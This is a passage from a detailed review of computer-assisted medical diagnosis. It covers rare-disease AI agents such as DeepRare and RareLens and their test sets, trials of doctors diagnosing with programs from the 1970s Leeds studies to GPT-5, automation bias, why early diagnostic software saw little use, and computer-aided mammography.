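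Studies of ordinary patients include too few cases of any one rare disease to test whether a program can recognize it. Researchers would need to see about three million people to find 30 with a disease that affects one in 100,000. Using collections of known cases is therefore the practical way to run this test, but measuring how often the program wrongly suggests the disease requires patients who do not have it.

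### DeepRare and its test cases

Zhao and colleagues built DeepRare and described it in *Nature* in February 2026. It is an agent system, in which a language model works through several steps and uses other software. DeepRare converts a patient's notes into standard terms for symptoms and signs, then searches medical websites and a bank of 67,795 solved cases. It proposes rare diseases, looks for evidence about each, and reassesses them. If it rejects them all, it searches more widely and tries again.

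The table gives the share of cases in which DeepRare and its underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, ranked the correct disease first. The systems received only the standard terms, without genetic data.

| Source of cases | Cases | DeepRare | DeepSeek-V3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature (MME) | 40 | 70% | 5% |
| Literature (LIRICAL) | 370 | 56% | 33% |
| Literature (DDD) | 2,283 | 43% | 34% |
| Uploaded by researchers (RAMEDIS) | 624 | 73% | 40% |
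| Uploaded by patients (MyGene2) | 146 | 73% | 21% |
| Hannover outpatient clinic | 88 | 57% | 42% |
| Boston hospital | 1,875 | 29% | 15% |
| Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | 975 | 58% | 42% |

DeepRare beat the plain model on every set. Its headline figure of 57% averages the scores from the seven public sets (all but Xinhua), so the smallest set, with 40 cases, counts as much as the largest. Weighting every case equally lowers DeepRare's result to about 44%, compared with 28% for DeepSeek-V3.

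Much of the gain on some sets came from finding similar solved cases. On the 40-case set, GPT-4o was right 2.5% of the time alone and 62.5% of the time with the case bank. Zhao and colleagues had removed identical cases from the bank, but very similar ones remained. DeepRare also helped when the bank had no cases of the patient's disease. Among about 150 such patients from Xinhua, it ranked the right disease first for 37%, compared with 26% for DeepSeek-V3.

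The Boston result most clearly shows the effect of choosing cases. Zhao and colleagues started with 331,794 discharge summaries and used a language model to remove the 318,976 (96%) that did not involve a rare disease. They then dropped 3,633 with incomplete information and tested DeepRare on the most recent of the rest. DeepRare's instructions limit it to suggesting rare diseases, which suits this kind of test and the system's intended users, who already suspect a rare disease. But if DeepRare ran on the whole original collection and were as accurate on all the rare-disease summaries as on those tested, its first suggestion would be right for only about 1% of the collection.

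The reference standard for the Boston cases was also weak, because a language model had inferred the rare diagnoses from codes in the records. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) shows that automated labels can be wrong. Its software found 223 hospital patients whose records referred to a rare disease, but human annotators confirmed a rare disease in only 145 of them. DeepRare's cases were selected differently, so their labels may have a different error rate. *MIMIC-RD* also found that the open models it tested mostly failed by ranking other conditions above the rare disease, even though the records usually contained relevant findings.

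DeepRare had similar trouble weighing evidence. Specialists examined 200 cases in which the correct disease was not among its top five diagnoses. They attributed 41% of these failures to giving findings the wrong weight, 38.5% to confusing the disease with a close mimic, and only 2.5% to factual errors in the reasoning. More specific evidence helped. Among 168 Xinhua patients with genetic sequencing, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for 40% without the genetic data and 69% with it. Exomiser, an older program that combines symptoms with genetic data, did so for 56%.

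Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five doctors who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64% of cases, and the doctors did so in 55%. The comparison used 163 of 200 selected cases because the doctors judged that the other 37 had too little information. The doctors saw only a list of standard terms instead of the patient's notes, and such a list can leave out a lot of useful information. When Haichao Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR only standard terms for patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, the share of patients with the right disease in its top five fell from 67% to 35%. The doctors might have done much better with the full notes.

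### Patients with harder diagnoses

Systems that do well on published cases can do poorly on patients whose own doctors could not diagnose them. On 1,243 public cases, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first 59% of the time, compared with 27% for its underlying model alone. Nguyen and colleagues then adapted it for 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American program for people whose conditions remain undiagnosed after ordinary medical investigation. On these patients, it scored 20%, compared with 17% for the model alone. Two doctors reviewed a sample of 120 patients without knowing which system had produced each answer, with a third to settle disagreements. They also found a modest improvement.

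The gain may have been smaller for several reasons. Someone writing up a solved case knows which findings turned out to matter, and the literature that liteOdyssey searches is more likely to describe patients like those in published cases. The network's patients also had unusual symptoms, often in several parts of the body. Even this sample left out the hardest cases, because it included only patients whom the network had eventually diagnosed.

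Rare diseases are also much harder to identify early in an investigation. RaDaR listed the right disease among its top five in 43% of published cases when the text stopped before the decisive tests, and in 70% when it included them. Haichao Chen and colleagues also ran it on the records of 113 patients with confirmed rare diseases, one visit at a time, allowing up to ten suggestions per visit. In 61% of cases, RaDaR named the final diagnosis before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. Its average lead was just under two months. But a list containing the right diagnosis could also contain up to nine wrong ones, and the study did not measure the burden of investigating them. Every patient had a rare disease, so the study also could not show how often RaDaR would prompt a needless search in patients without one.

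Language models do not always diagnose rare diseases more accurately than older software. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) tested general models on 5,213 published cases and found them less accurate than traditional rare-disease programs. RaDaR later did better than both on the same collection, listing the right disease in its top five 48% of the time.

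### Finding rare diseases among ordinary patients

Two teams tested whether a system could pick out patients with rare diseases from a mixed group. Zhao and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with a small classifier they had trained for this task and added to DeepRare. They used 1,227 patients with rare diseases and 4,825 people who were healthy or had common diseases. Xi Chen and colleagues built RareLens, which combines the judgements of several language models. Its screening component uses only what a doctor would know at a first visit, such as the history and physical examination. They tested it on 31,505 cases and then on a separate group of 1,287.

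The last column of the table shows how often a "rare" label would be right if 4% of patients had a rare disease and each system's sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same.

| System | Rare cases in test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Predictive value in test | Predictive value at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 91% | 63% | 27% | 6% |
| DeepRare's classifier | 20% | 86% | 4% | 84% | 46% |
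| RareLens, main test | 27% | 78% | 6.5% | 82% | 33% |
| RareLens, separate group | 29% | 78% | at least 15% | at most 68% | at most 18% |

DeepSeek-V3 found nearly all the rare diseases by labelling most patients as having one. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the model as a specialist in rare diseases. The trained classifier did far better, but more than half of its "rare" labels would still be wrong if 4% of patients had a rare disease.

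RareLens's main test may have been too easy. Its cases came from published reports of rare diseases and from general hospital records, and the system could have used the difference in style to tell which patients had rare diseases. In the separate group, the reported accuracy implies a false-positive rate of at least 15%, more than double the rate in the main test.

Doctors working without RareLens recognized 37% of the rare cases in that group, compared with 78% for RareLens. Xi Chen and colleagues emphasize this difference, but the doctors' overall accuracy implies that they wrongly suspected a rare disease in no more than about 8% of the other patients, at most about half as many false alarms as RareLens raised. If 4% of patients had a rare disease, at least 17% of the doctors' suspicions would be right, compared with at most about 17% of RareLens's.

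## Did doctors diagnose better with a program?

Testing a program against doctors, as the RareLens study did, does not show what happens when a doctor uses the program. The program improves a diagnosis only if the doctor would have been wrong, the program is right, and the doctor accepts its suggestion. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, even an accurate program adds little. A wrong suggestion can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

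Most studies since the 1970s found that doctors diagnosed somewhat better with a program. In the early studies, much of the improvement probably came from the forms and feedback that came with the program. In recent trials, doctors using a language model often did better than unaided doctors but worse than the model alone.

### The Leeds studies of 1974 and 1975

The Leeds surgeons improved while de Dombal's team was studying them. In 1974, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in the *British Medical Journal* on 552 patients with acute abdominal pain. The program was right in 91.5% of cases and the most senior doctor in 81.2%, similar to the 1972 results. During the trial, the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. Needless operations also fell sharply, so the surgeons had become better at telling which patients needed surgery, not just quicker to operate.

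After the trial closed in August 1972, both figures moved back towards their earlier levels. This suggests that something about the trial, rather than a general advance in surgery, had helped. The program's advice probably wasn't the only cause, because the team had kept the printouts from the surgeons during the 1971 trial. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that doctors benefited from constant feedback on their diagnoses and from having to record findings in the form the computer required. Leeds results from 1975 fit this explanation, because doctors' accuracy rose from 73% to 84% and then fell when the feedback stopped.

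### The 1986 study

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested the program at eight British centres with more than 250 doctors, comparing 4,075 patients seen before it was introduced with 12,662 seen afterwards. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of all patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

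The program was right in only 68% of the cases that doctors entered, far below its score in Leeds. The doctors' accuracy rose by 20 points while they used it, and they ended up only slightly less accurate than the program.

One reason for the improvement was that doctors left fewer diagnoses blank, which the researchers counted as errors. The first doctor recorded no diagnosis for 14% of patients before the program arrived and for only 2% afterwards. At baseline, the diagnoses doctors did record were right about 53% of the time (45.6 ÷ 86). At that rate, diagnosing the extra 12% of patients would have raised accuracy by about 6 points without any better reasoning. Firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common, so the drop in blanks explains only part of the improvement.

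At four of the centres, the researchers gave 112 doctors different combinations of the form, the program and feedback to try to separate their effects. Accuracy rose from 45.7% at baseline to 56.7% with forms alone and 64.8% with forms and the program. With all three, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

The 11-point gain with the forms comes from a comparison with an earlier period, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as doctors taking more care because they knew someone was checking their work. The further 8-point gain with the program is better evidence, since both groups used the forms and knew about the study. But the researchers did not assign the doctors at random, so those who used the computer may have differed in other ways. Adams and colleagues warned against attributing all of the improvement to the computer, because the whole package encouraged inexperienced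 doctors to do the work properly.

### A randomized trial of the Leeds program

Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) looked for stronger evidence in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*. They criticized the 1986 study for pooling results from eight centres that had used different protocols and designs. Only one of the 15 studies they examined for effects on patients or doctors' decisions met their standard. In that trial, published in 1992, Wellwood and colleagues randomly assigned 40 hospital doctors to four groups. The doctors then saw 5,193 patients with possible appendicitis.

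| What the doctors had | Patients | Appendicitis recognized at first | Patients admitted | Needless operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1,610 | 29 of 102 (28%) | 43% | 1.9% |
| Forms | 1,598 | 39 of 92 (42%) | 38% | 1.5% |
| Forms and program | 986 | 35 of 73 (48%) | 39% | 1.2% |
| Forms, program and monthly feedback | 999 | 26 of 57 (46%) | 34% | 1.2% |

Forms alone account for most of the improvement. They raised the share of appendicitis cases that doctors recognized by 14 percentage points, and adding the program raised it by less than 6 more, a difference of a few patients. The differences among all four groups could be due to chance. After allowing for variation between individual doctors, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues calculate a 7% probability of differences this large if the aids had no effect. The evidence that admissions fell is much stronger, but adding the program to the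 forms did not reduce them further.

The trial may understate what the program could do, because doctors with access to it had its output before making their diagnosis in only 39% of cases. The trial was also too small to show whether patients benefited. Burst appendices were about half as common in the aided groups, but there were only 46 in the whole trial, so the difference was not statistically significant.

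According to the review, the main benefit came from forms that required the doctor to write down a diagnosis. In 1989, Sutton had similarly credited structured data collection and, to a lesser extent, feedback. Under the assumptions in the 2006 review, a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer program.

Liu, Wyatt and colleagues also combined 13 studies that compared programs with unaided doctors. The programs raised 38% fewer false alarms but may have missed more cases of disease, which suggests using them to confirm appendicitis rather than to rule it out. The diagnostic odds ratio, the measure of accuracy used, is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. It was three times as high when developers tested their own program as when outsiders did.

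### Iliad and QMR in doctors' hands

Programs for general medicine did not include a standard form that could improve the doctor's examination, and researchers tested them on written cases. For *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) recruited 216 people at three American medical centers that had not helped develop the programs. The participants were divided equally among faculty members, residents and final-year medical students. Each used either Iliad or QMR on nine of 36 difficult cases, the same cases that researchers later gave to DXplain and two language models. Participants listed their diagnoses before and after consulting the program.

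The lists' mean quality score rose from 5.7 to 6.1. The correct diagnosis appeared on 39.5% of lists before the consultation and 45.4% after it, a net gain of 115 cases. Participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, about one in seven of the lists that had originally contained it.

Students improved more than residents and faculty, perhaps because the programs suggested diseases that the more experienced doctors had already considered. QMR users improved more than Iliad users. But nobody reconsidered a case without a program, so Friedman and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from thinking about the case a second time.

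*Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) examined why help from QMR varied. In the study, 108 doctors worked through written cases that differed in difficulty and in how well QMR could be expected to handle them. The doctors did better on the easier cases and on those for which QMR could offer better information. They were also more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even among irrelevant suggestions. This partly answers the worry from the 1994 comparison that doctors would miss the useful entries in long lists. Every doctor had QMR, so the study could not measure how much it improved their diagnoses.

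Suggestions may also help more if they come before the doctor has settled on an explanation. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014) describes a randomized trial in which 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking for further information, and their accuracy was 6 percentage points higher than that of unaided doctors. Another group gave a diagnosis first, then saw which alternatives they had not yet ruled out, and did not do significantly better than the unaided group. Most programs, including QMR as Friedman and colleagues tested it, gave their advice at this later stage.

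### Trials with language models

The first well-known randomized trial of a language model for diagnosis is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had access to GPT-4 scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

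The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial ruled out a large benefit but not a moderate one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts or dismissed advice that contradicted their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

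Later trials more often found a benefit, and some found a large one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) tested 60 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model among trained doctors. It did not measure the effect of the training, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that training makes the difference.

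Haichao Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR, their rare-disease model, with 84 doctors from 28 Chinese hospitals, 76 of whom finished. Each doctor diagnosed five cases, using internet search either alone or with RaDaR. Accuracy was 21 points higher with RaDaR. Comparing RaDaR with internet search is a more demanding test than comparing it with no help, but the test concerned the rare diseases the team had built the model for.

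In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, up to ten difficult kidney disease cases. One group worked unaided. The other group entered their own diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions, and could then revise their answers. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2% of unaided answers, 57.5% of answers after GPT-5's suggestions, and 77.1% of GPT-5's own answers.

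Before seeing the suggestions, the aided group was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the unaided group. The gap may be partly chance, but some participants may also have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise. If so, comparing their answers before and after the suggestions would exaggerate the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups' final answers is the fairer measure. Even that difference might have been smaller if the unaided group had been able to look things up, as Goh's control group could.

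Not every recent trial found a gain in accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a randomized trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Doctors who used it to diagnose rheumatic diseases worked faster but were no more accurate.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. It is hard to measure in an ordinary trial if the model is usually right, because doctors see few wrong suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) addressed this by planting errors in the advice. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had received 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output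 critically. For half the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors.

Doctors who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received a set altered to include errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores for those cases fell by about 28 points. That is a large drop given that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

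The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, even for trained doctors who are free to ignore it. It does not show that the flawed advice was worse than none, because every doctor had access to ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers also chose how many errors to plant and how serious to make them, so the result does not show how much harm a model's own errors would do.

A doctor who agrees with a program's wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) allowed for this in a study of 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An assistant running on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it suggested possible diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctor saw them in only about half.

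The assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Doctors would therefore probably have made most of these errors anyway. Seeing the suggestion could account for only the remaining 17 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant, and the unaided doctors could not use any reference sources.

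Bentegeac and colleagues saw little automation bias. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. But 69 is about a quarter of the aided group's answers, which matches the share that were right at first, so it seems to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must have been higher among doctors who had the right answer and saw a wrong suggestion, though the number of such doctors is unknown.

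Doctors may find a wrong answer harder to reject when it comes with evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They used CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites sources for its answers, running on the open model Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then change their own.

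In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary the sources, so doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Still, the very large difference suggests that doctors used the citations to decide whether to trust CORA's answer over their own. This usually helped them, because CORA was right more often when its sources seemed to support its answer.

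### When the pair does worse than the better partner

The CORA study can also show why a doctor with a program may do worse than the program alone. Its published counts are enough to sort all 736 decisions by who was right at first:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 decisions, 467 right at the end | 48 decisions, 31 right at the end |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 decisions, 110 right at the end | 44 decisions, none right at the end |

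The doctors were right in 70.8% of decisions on their own and 82.6% with CORA. CORA alone was more accurate than either, with 644 of the 736 right, or 87.5%.

When the two agree on the right answer, the doctor nearly always keeps it, so the result depends mainly on their disagreements. Write X for the number of cases in which only the program is right and Y for the number in which only the doctor is right. Let *a* be the share of X in which the doctor accepts the program's answer, and *r* the share of Y in which the doctor keeps the right answer. The pair does better than the doctor alone if

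a × X > (1 − r) × Y

and better than the program alone if

r × Y > (1 − a) × X

For CORA, X is 171, Y is 48, and *a* and *r* are both about 0.64. The doctors accepted 110 of CORA's correct answers and gave up 17 of their own, so the pair easily met the first condition. It failed the second because the doctors kept 31 correct answers against CORA's advice but turned down 61 of CORA's. Even if they had rejected every wrong suggestion, they would have kept only 48 and still done worse than CORA alone.

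The second condition becomes harder to meet as the program improves, because Y shrinks and X grows. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 gave a correct suggestion in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, and the doctor's final answer was still wrong in 93 of them. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a similar result from another 2026 trial, by Everett and colleagues. Doctors in that trial scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with an AI system, depending on which of two ways they worked with it. The system scored 90% alone.

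A doctor using a program can also do worse than a doctor alone if the program is weak on the cases at hand. *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system* describes a 2021 randomized trial in which 102 medical students diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease, some with the help of the program Ada. In the third case, 35% of the unaided students ranked the correct disease first, compared with 20% of those using Ada. Ada itself ranked it first in only 4% of attempts. With so few students, the difference between the two groups could be chance, but it would also fit with some students giving up a correct answer for Ada's wrong suggestion. Students using Ada did better in the first case, ranking the correct disease first 47% of the time, compared with 37% for unaided students and 29% for Ada alone.

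## Why did adoption stall?

By the mid-1990s doctors could buy QMR, DXplain and Iliad, yet *Decision-Support Systems* (1994), an overview in a medical informatics yearbook, found few such programs in routine clinical use. The Leeds program had better evidence but did not spread widely either. The best-supported explanations are that these programs took doctors extra time and could help only those who thought to consult them. The cost of upkeep and doubts about benefit also slowed adoption.

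### Time and data entry

Hasman reports that the desktop version of the Leeds program took a doctor five minutes per case, which he considers far too long for someone who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. Using it for every patient would take 75 to 100 minutes a day. The program covered only abdominal pain, so few doctors would have needed it that often, but they also had less reason to learn it.

Programs that covered more diseases required more typing. An INTERNIST-I user had to translate the patient's findings into a vocabulary that grew to about 5,000 terms, such as "abdomen pain right upper quadrant exacerbated by exercise". According to Miller, only people with an account on a particular computer at Stanford could run cases directly, and getting an account required a federal research grant.

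Van Ginneken (1999), in *Diagnostic Support*, argues that INTERNIST-I was largely unsuitable for routine care because much of the information doctors had to enter was already in the patient's notes. Linking a program to the notes was difficult because most specialists still used paper, and the terms in electronic records often matched a program's vocabulary only partly. Doctors also sometimes entered a finding just to see how the program would respond, so software could not safely copy everything they typed into the record.

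Doctors rarely used Isabel, a British web-based program for children's illnesses, even though it accepted ordinary English, so coded vocabularies were probably not the main obstacle to adoption. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006) reports on 80 junior doctors at four hospitals who could use Isabel for five months when they were unsure of a diagnosis. They tried to open it 595 times, equivalent to 8.6% of the 6,903 eligible assessments. They entered a patient's details on 177 of those occasions and completed the consultation on 125.

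The 8.6% is a poor measure of how often doctors wanted help. Many attempts to use Isabel failed because of a shortage of computers, missing passwords or slow connections. The share of attempts that got as far as a patient's details ranged from 14% at one hospital to 87% at another, so local conditions probably mattered a lot. The study also made doctors record their own diagnoses and plans first, a step that many found cumbersome and that Isabel did not normally require.

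Even with free text, users spent more time preparing a query than using the results. In the experiment described in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, participants working on simulated cases took a median of six minutes to pick out the findings and record their first decisions. Isabel produced its suggestions in less than two seconds, and participants then needed one minute to read them and revise their decisions.

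### Doctors who saw no need

Doctors who are sure of a diagnosis have little reason to spend even a minute checking it. Hasman describes a 1996 study by Vissers and colleagues in which residents treated fractures in an emergency department. Before consulting a program of treatment protocols, the residents were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans, but fewer than 60% of their diagnoses were correct.

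This single study covered trainees in one kind of work, and it did not test whether confidence stopped them from using a program. But the Isabel study also suggests that doctors are poor judges of when they need help. Their ratings of how useful the advice was correlated only weakly with how much their diagnoses improved (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). Ramnarayan and colleagues therefore suggest that using such a program for all patients may be better than letting doctors choose when to use it.

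Van Ginneken also points out that when a disease was missing from a program's list of suggestions, the doctor could not easily tell whether the program had rejected it or its knowledge base had never included it. Doctors who knew enough to check whether the program covered the right diseases needed its help less.

### What doctors said they wanted

Some researchers blamed doctors' attitudes. *Why doctors don't use computers* reports that attitudes significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital's information system. But Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, found little general hostility to diagnostic programs. They surveyed 146 physicians, of whom 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 worked at Stanford or in affiliated practices and had not signed up. The physicians rated what a program should be able to do,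 on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important):

| A program should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
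| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The physicians wanted explanations most and did not demand perfect accuracy. They preferred programs to help with their work rather than take it over. Surgeons were the most reluctant, accepting an average of 4.4 of eight proposed uses of computers, compared with 6.0 for physicians in medical specialties.

The physicians also rated how likely various bad effects were. They expected somewhat more government control and higher costs, but on average thought serious legal and ethical problems unlikely. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a weak explanation for the early lack of interest, at least among these physicians. Of the 17 effects listed, they thought it least likely that programs would use their time less efficiently.

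That expectation was too optimistic, which shows the limits of asking people about tools they have hardly used. The sample also probably favored enthusiasts, since more than half had signed up for a course on the subject and only 41% of the other physicians contacted had replied. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect very different results nationwide but acknowledged they could not be certain.

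### The "Greek Oracle"

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, put part of the blame on developers, including their own team at Pittsburgh. They argued that early programs had followed an overambitious model in which the doctor hands over the whole case and waits for a verdict, as if consulting an oracle. INTERNIST-I worked this way, leaving the doctor little to do except supply findings.

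QMR instead let doctors ask for help with one part of a case, and it usually answered within seconds or a few minutes. A doctor could use it as an electronic textbook to find out, for example, which symptoms and signs would best confirm suspected lupus. It could also suggest diseases from a few findings. Given fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell level, it listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's inner lining first. Doctors could also propose their own diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and what to check next. QMR still offered a full consultation like INTERNIST-I's.

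QMR's sales eventually faltered, so the oracle design was at most part of the problem. Miller suspects that buyers received too little training. His team had given free copies to physicians who attended a tutorial lasting three half-days at meetings of the American College of Physicians. It found that even very capable physicians could not use QMR productively after a one-hour lecture and demonstration. They had to work on problems that mattered to them, with an experienced user beside them. QMR had made each consultation much shorter, but learning to use it still took considerable time.

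### Upkeep and doubts about benefit

Miller estimated that building and maintaining the INTERNIST-I and QMR knowledge base took about 50 person-years. He reported that the known findings for a typical disease change by only 1% to 3% a year, but the team had hundreds of diseases to update. Funding agencies eventually stopped treating this work as research, so a mature program needed support from its home institution, users' fees or a commercial buyer. Van Ginneken thought professional organizations should take over the medical content, because research groups rarely had the resources to maintain it.

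The upkeep these programs needed helps explain why some disappeared, but not why doctors made little use of the ones they had. DXplain's survival shows that a committed institution could manage it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) argued more simply that the programs were not yet good enough. Those that compared patients with stored disease profiles had trouble with unusual forms of a disease, changes over time and the effects of earlier treatment. Programs that used rules, as MYCIN did, had succeeded mostly outside medicine, in jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, where an occasional failure did less harm.

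Later evidence partly supports this view. QMR's top five suggestions left out the right diagnosis for most of the Calgary patients, and most trials found only modest improvements when doctors used a program. In the Isabel study, the advice led doctors to add the final diagnosis in 3 of 104 cases. Doctors who get that kind of help so rarely may reasonably stop consulting the program. But low accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the Leeds program and MYCIN did well against specialists and still were not widely used.

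### Tools that spread

In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller (1994) called the usual story of failure misleading. No single diagnostic program was widely used, but diagnostic software as a whole was widespread. Much of it was simple, and much of it was built into other equipment. *Decision support systems fact and fiction* gives the examples of blood analyzers and electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity.

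An ECG machine already has the signal it needs, so it can print a suggested reading next to the tracing without anyone typing in findings. Similarly, when a doctor orders a drug electronically, drug-interaction software compares it with the patient's other prescriptions and warns the doctor if the combination may be dangerous. Both tools work even if the doctor doesn't suspect a mistake. They also deal with a narrow question, and the doctor can check the answer against the tracing or the list of drugs.

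According to van Ginneken, developers moved towards alerts and reminders because laboratory results, vital signs and, later, prescriptions became available in computer-readable form. Ramnarayan and colleagues cite a systematic review in which systems for prescribing advice and preventive-care reminders were more effective in practice than diagnostic programs. They attribute this largely to the systems being built into electronic records. The systems also had easier tasks, since checking two drugs against a list is much simpler than finding the cause of a fever.

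A tool built into the medical record can still give bad advice. The Epic sepsis model, for example, came with hospitals' record software, but most of its alerts in Michigan were false. Van Ginneken warned that doctors might ignore automatic comments if too many were irrelevant, or might rely on them too much.

### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided mammography shows even more clearly that a tool can spread without proven benefit. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for a radiologist to review. American regulators approved it in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older Americans, began paying more for its use. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and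 colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2008 radiologists used the software for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients. Using the software cost more than $400 million a year.

*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the dramatic increase to this payment. The timing fits, but digital mammography was also spreading in those years and probably made the software easier to use.

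Early tests on selected mammograms had looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had cancers that appeared after a normal screening result. With the software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42% of the readings for these 31 women, up from 32%. They also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%. About a quarter of the women in this test had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening. If both increases held there, radiologists would recall about 140 more healthy women for each additional cancer they found.

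Lehman and colleagues examined 625,625 digital screening mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. They followed each woman for up to a year to see whether she had cancer.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| False-positive rate | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
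| Cancers confined to the milk ducts found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Radiologists using the software found more early cancers confined to the milk ducts, but not more invasive ones, and overall accuracy did not improve. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this result comes from a subgroup. The result would fit with automation bias, though, and they cite an earlier study in which radiologists were less likely to act on some visible abnormalities that the software had not marked.

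The low base rate of cancer makes the radiologist's job harder. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even under the most optimistic assumptions about the software, it would reveal one additional cancer per 1,000 women. Radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

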